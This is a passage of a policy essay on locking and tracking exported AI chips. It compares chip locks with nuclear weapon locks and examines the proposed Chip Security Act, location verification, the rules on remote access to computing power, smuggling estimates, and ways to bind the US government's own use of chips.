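The best argument for imperfect chip locks is that chips age quickly. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for around three years and note that a new generation may replace it after two. If the manufacturer fixes the known weaknesses in each generation, attackers have to find new ones.

Ukraine might have needed as long as 18 months to gain control of its missiles, whose warheads would have lasted another five to ten years. An 18-month delay would have used up 15% to 30% of that time, but it would use up half the life of a chip that is useful for three years.

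The model probably understates this effect because it assumes a chip loses value steadily. If the value of its computing power instead halves every year as better chips appear, the first of its four years accounts for 53% of the total, not 25%. A delay of 12 months then raises the break-even point from 24,400 chips to about 41,700.

A chip also has to run for a long time to be of much use. Someone who unlocks a bomb can use it that day, but a government that unlocks its chips may still need months to train a large model. Other states would have that time to respond if they knew what was happening.

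Manufacturers could gain more time by varying the design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest doing this so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of chips. With four equally common versions, each needing its own $500 million attack method, the break-even point would rise to about 97,600 chips, but the manufacturer would have to pay to design and test all four.

A government could start working on the lock before the key holder acts, which weakens the argument. Licensed chips work normally, so it could study a few hundred of them while its companies used the rest. If it had found a way to bypass the lock by the time the licences stopped, there would be almost no delay. What it learned from one generation might also help with the next, unless the manufacturer changed the lock considerably. And a country that could no longer import new chips would probably keep its old ones running for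 longer than three or four years, so any delay would matter less.

A delay is therefore most valuable against a government that did not expect to lose its licences, because one that distrusted the key holder from the start would have the most reason to prepare.

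## Whom the chip controls now proposed would bind

The Chip Security Act, the chip control closest to becoming American law, would require exporters to track where their AI chips are, but a chip that ended up in the wrong country would keep running. A second measure, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the computing power that foreign data centres can supply to Chinese companies, and it does not depend on anything inside the chip.

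The three conditions for a lock must be adjusted slightly for a control that only reports. A report on a chip's location binds a party if that party cannot forge the report, cannot order whoever receives it to ignore it, and cannot get what it wants from the chip before anyone acts. The government that receives the report must also want to act on it.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

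In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version, which lets the Department of Commerce choose the mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. In an audit, someone visits the data centre and counts the chips. An attestation here is a company's signed statement that it can account for all its chips, not a chip's signed report on its own state. A location tracker would most likely work by timing the signals a chip exchanges with a trusted server. One mechanism could be enough, so a chip might be exported unmodified.

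The committee's version also gives Commerce more time. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, compares its deadlines with those of the 2025 bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Exported chips would need a mechanism within a year of enactment, instead of 180 days. Commerce would have two years, instead of one, to assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and up to two more to require them. It would no longer have to require them at all, because "may" has replaced "shall". If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until December 2030, when a chip exported today would be past its three-year useful life. Rehman notes that Commerce could move faster.

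Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", not random, so an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can bring missing chips back for the day or borrow replacements.

On 28 June Representative Bill Huizenga offered the bill, with further changes, as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) requires the mechanisms to follow the recommendations of a Commerce report due within 210 days, whereas the March version required them "to the maximum extent practicable". The March version also required companies to tell the government when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be. Under the June version, Commerce "may" include this duty in its rules, and if it doesn't, companies could leave such failures unreported.

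### Does the bill rule out a kill switch?

The June amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. An operating licence would presumably be excluded too, since it stops or slows a chip. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

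The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporter's defence of the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the bill's wording is weaker. Under the clause, the Act cannot be read as ordering the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. The clause does not plainly forbid the department to require one under another power, and the same list of exclusions leaves its other enforcement powers intact. The later assessments must also examine ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips, which is what a lock does. A court might still treat the clause as a ban, but a foreign buyer who already suspects American chips would have reason to ask for clearer language.

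The defence bill is likely to pass, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. The negotiators expected to release the text within days, so on 4 December it was still uncertain whether the exclusion of kill switches and geofencing would remain in it.

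### Can companies do it, and at what cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, has called such mandates potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. That account comes from Foster, who wants the bill to pass, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also notes that Nvidia has said its chips can already gather the necessary data.

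Nvidia cannot easily maintain that location checks are impossible, because it announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, uses the records in its audits.

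But the tool covers only a little over 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the number of H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November. The signed reports it relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and the H200 is older than both. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. The trade association and Foster could both be partly right, because a software check on new chips is much easier than a reliable check on every chip already abroad.

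The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares the available methods on how accurate, secure and easy to repeat they are, and on whether a regulator can verify the result. It rates timed signals above other ways of locating a chip remotely, and above inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in chips for examination. CSET recommends a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up on anything suspicious.

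CSET concludes that such a system would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that it has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai but not one data centre from another in the same city. A signal at the speed of light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a tiny unexplained delay affects the location estimate. An attacker with enough resources could also fake a chip's location.

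Timed signals give limited visibility into chips that are not yet installed, such as those in transit or in a warehouse, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The H200s stored in Hong Kong, for example, would have sent no signals, so a verifier could not have used signals to tell them from stolen chips.

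Suppose the system tracks a million exported chips, smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, and all 10,000 have stopped responding. If 2% of the other chips are also silent in a given month because of repairs, storage or network faults, investigators have about 29,800 silent chips to explain, and about a third of those are smuggled. If 10% of the other chips are silent, the total rises to 109,000, and only about 9% are smuggled. Smuggled chips would probably go silent in batches from the same buyer, which would help investigators decide where to look first, but they would still need enough staff to investigate.

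The cost estimates differ partly because they cover different things. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its preferred system includes inspections, which are probably much more expensive than a firmware update. The Congressional Budget Office expects the March version of the bill to cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, for the equivalent of ten more full-time staff. They would write rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so few would be free to visit data centres. The estimate excludes what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, because budget law does not count the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

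CSET also wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Strategic Air Command's handling of the Minuteman locks is a good argument for this. Nvidia earns money on a chip even if the chip later reaches a smuggler, and it has often opposed tighter export rules. If Nvidia ran the checks, the government would depend on a company with little reason to look hard for missing chips.

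### A duty on the owner

A location check cannot detect a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be and the company uses them over the internet. Chinese AI companies have relied on such arrangements to use Nvidia chips they could not import.

The rule that took effect on 19 November deals with this through licences. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, describes a licence requirement for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The data centre's owner must therefore identify its customers and either obtain a licence or turn some away. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the rule matters particularly to Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia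 and Singapore. Nvidia is applying it worldwide and supports efforts in Congress to write it into law.

The rule requires the foreign owner to obey the exporting government, a duty that was missing from the comparison between chips and PALs. The owner has good reason to comply as long as it wants more chips or does business in the United States. Such a duty is closer to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, or to Britain's procedures on its submarines, than to a lock.

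One report already suggests that the rule could matter. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. But a customer can hide behind a front company, or a dishonest owner can keep two sets of books, and nothing in the chip stops the computing if the fraud succeeds.

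### Five cases

The following table assumes that the chip has a lock, such as an operating licence, because PALs are evidence about locks. The current bill does not require a lock.

| Party to bind | Who wants the lock | Who would hold the key | Who has the chip | The PAL record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or smuggler | Exporting state, and the owner if the chip is stolen | Owner, chip company or American regulator | Thief, smuggler or their customer | Supports it, most clearly for theft |
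| Buyer in a cooperative host state | Exporting state and host state | Chip company or American regulator | Buyer or its data centre | Supports it |
| Buyer whose host state helps it evade | Exporting state | Chip company or American regulator | Buyer, with the host state's protection | Weakens it |
| Rival state under a treaty | Every party, while the treaty suits it | Several states together | Rival state | Says nothing |
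| Chip-making state itself | Perhaps its legislature, courts or voters | An agency or company under its own law | Its agencies and favoured firms | Weakens it |

**Thieves and smugglers.** A thief with a locked chip is in much the same position as one with a locked bomb. The owner, the chip maker and the police all want the lock to hold, and the thief has no authority over any of them. The owner could even hold the key, as with a stolen phone, which would meet Nvidia's objection to anyone else controlling the chip.

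An owner's key would not stop a smuggler who bought the chips legally or worked with the buyer. The exporting state would need its own key and a location check to show which licences to stop renewing. Smuggling is also a much bigger problem than theft. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about the CSET report, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

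At that scale, the lock might have to withstand a government as well as smugglers. With the break-even model's illustrative figures, an attack becomes profitable above about 24,400 chips if the same method works on all of them. A government that wanted to keep hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips running would be well past that point. PALs are therefore good evidence that a lock can make a stolen chip useless to a thief, but weaker evidence that it can disable chips that have already reached a country whose government wants to use them.

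Congress has so far chosen to track chips rather than lock them, although PALs are a precedent for locks against thieves and offer little support for tracking. Tracking may still be the right choice, since it is cheaper, will be ready sooner, and gives honest customers less reason to object. But its supporters should cite other precedents, such as the inspection of nuclear material.

**Buyers in a cooperative country.** Malaysia or Singapore could play much the same role for AI chips as Belgium does for American bombs. If the host government is willing to admit inspectors and prosecute a company that tampers with its chips, the company cannot count on having months to try to break the lock. The owner's legal duties would be the main safeguard, as the American squadron is for the bombs at Kleine Brogel. A lock would mainly help if a company decided it could do without its American suppliers,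 because its chips would stop working when the licences expired.

The June amendment also allows something like the American custodians of the Cold War. Under one of its mechanisms, a company headquartered in the United States regularly states that it has kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The staff at a site abroad would then work for a company under American law. They would have no soldiers to support them, and would probably have to leave if the host government told them to.

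**Buyers with a government's help.** A host state might shelter a company that breaks the rules, or break them itself. Then inspectors may not get into the building, local courts will not help, and the state's laboratories can work on the chips. The buyer still lacks the key and cannot order its release, but the third condition is in doubt, as it was for Ukraine. Wiesner had the same doubt about the American locks of 1962, so the PAL record weakens the case that a chip lock would bind such a buyer.

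Tracking is no more effective against such a state. The host can refuse to admit auditors, and it may have the skill to fake a location in a check that uses timed signals. The exporting state could respond by cutting off further deliveries, which requires no lock.

**A rival under a treaty.** The current American measures are a poor starting point for an agreement with China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection to adding the three bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act would have the United States monitor other countries' chips without anyone monitoring its own. A treaty that bound both sides would need inspectors in American data centres too.

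The bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because inspectors for a later treaty could use it. An early record would make it harder to hide chips that had been abroad for years, but it would leave out Chinese-made chips and all the chips in the United States.

### Could Washington bind itself?

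The United States could in principle put locks on the chips that its own agencies and companies use, but none of the measures before Congress would do this. The June amendment does not apply to chips in the United States, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States".

If Congress dropped the exemption and also required an operating licence for every large group of AI chips at home, a company that the government wanted to stop would be in the position of an American captain with a locked weapon. It would not have the key, it could not order an official to sign a licence, and the police could arrive long before its engineers found a way round the lock. So the nuclear record gives some support to a lock that a government uses against companies under its own law.

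A favoured company would receive its licence. The June amendment already allows Commerce to vary the required mechanism "by geographical region and by party". This is sensible, since some buyers are much more likely to divert chips than others. But a similar clause in a domestic law would let an administration be strict with its critics and lenient with its friends, and a lock would make that favouritism more effective because the critics' chips would stop working.

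A federal agency would be harder to bind than a company. If the Commerce Department held the key, the president could order it to sign for the Pentagon, just as the president can order the release of a weapon's unlock code. If a chip company held the key, the government could threaten its business or pass a law compelling it to sign. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests how much pressure a company might face.

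The lock would probably also fail on the third condition. The leading chip designers are American companies, so a US agency could get help bypassing the lock from the engineers who made it, or ask the companies for chips without one, while a foreign laboratory would have neither option.

A better arrangement would give part of the key to someone outside the executive branch. Congress could require two signatures on every licence for a very large training run, one from the Commerce Department and one from a panel of federal judges, and refuse to fund government chips that would run without both. The president appoints federal judges but cannot dismiss them or tell them how to rule, so they would be much more independent than the staff officer who reportedly has half of the French nuclear codes.

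The main argument against restraining the president's nuclear authority is the need for speed. That argument hardly applies to chips, because delaying a large training run by a few days for review would rarely be a disaster. The American failure to restrain the president's authority is therefore weaker evidence about chips than it first appears.

The weak point would be the exceptions. An administration would ask to be allowed to act alone in an emergency and to keep military projects secret, and it would probably get both. The June amendment, which restrains only exporters, already has a waiver. Commerce can set aside any of the amendment's requirements after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, it must find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that Commerce's other powers have not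 dealt with unregulated foreign chips. Those conditions are demanding, but the executive branch decides whether it has met them.

The government would also start with a large stock of chips that had no lock. Presidents gradually ended civilian custody of nuclear bombs without any change in the law, and a divided key to the chips might not last either.

A domestic lock might be more useful for exposing a secret project than for preventing one. If a judge had to sign, an agency that wanted to train a dangerous model would have to either explain itself to somebody outside the chain of command or break the law with the help of engineers who might object. Congress could get part of this benefit without a lock by requiring agencies to report their large training runs to a committee that can hear secret evidence. A determined president could withhold the reports, but would then have to keep more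 people quiet.

Congress is closer to binding the president on exports. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress could then review a decision like President Trump's to allow H200 sales to China. The bill doesn't rely on hardware, and its restraint on the president is modest, because a sale could go ahead if Congress did nothing for 30 days, and the president could probably veto a resolution against it.

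A foreign state could also hold a share of the key. The United States does not make all its own advanced chips. According to CSIS, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023, and Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of the equipment. Together, these countries could in principle refuse to make unlocked chips for Washington. At present, however, Washington is pressing its partners to adopt its own controls. The third bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls on chip-making equipment with American ones.

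### Government power to block training

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. That November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

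Such a law could work through inspectors and court orders, without any lock in the chips. But it would make the government like a key holder, because a company would need the government's permission to proceed and the government would not need the company's. PALs work the same way, and they were worth having although they never bound the president. A law that stopped a reckless company would also be useful, even if it did nothing to stop a government agency from being reckless.

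How useful this government power would be depends on where the danger lies. It directly addresses the risk that a company trains a dangerous model in a race with its competitors. But it could make things worse if the worry is that a government might use very capable AI against its own citizens or its rivals, because the government could hold back every private developer while continuing its own projects. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Amodei's plan for a different reason, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would end up shaping the rules in their own favour. Better hardware would not remove that worry, because it too is about who influences the key holder.

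Congress could reduce the danger by applying the same tests to government projects and giving the outside evaluators a right to publish, or at least to report to Congress, when an agency overruled them. It could also give the power to block a run to a body whose members the president could not remove at will. This body would resemble the civilian commission that once kept the cores of American bombs, except that Congress would have to bar the president from directing it.
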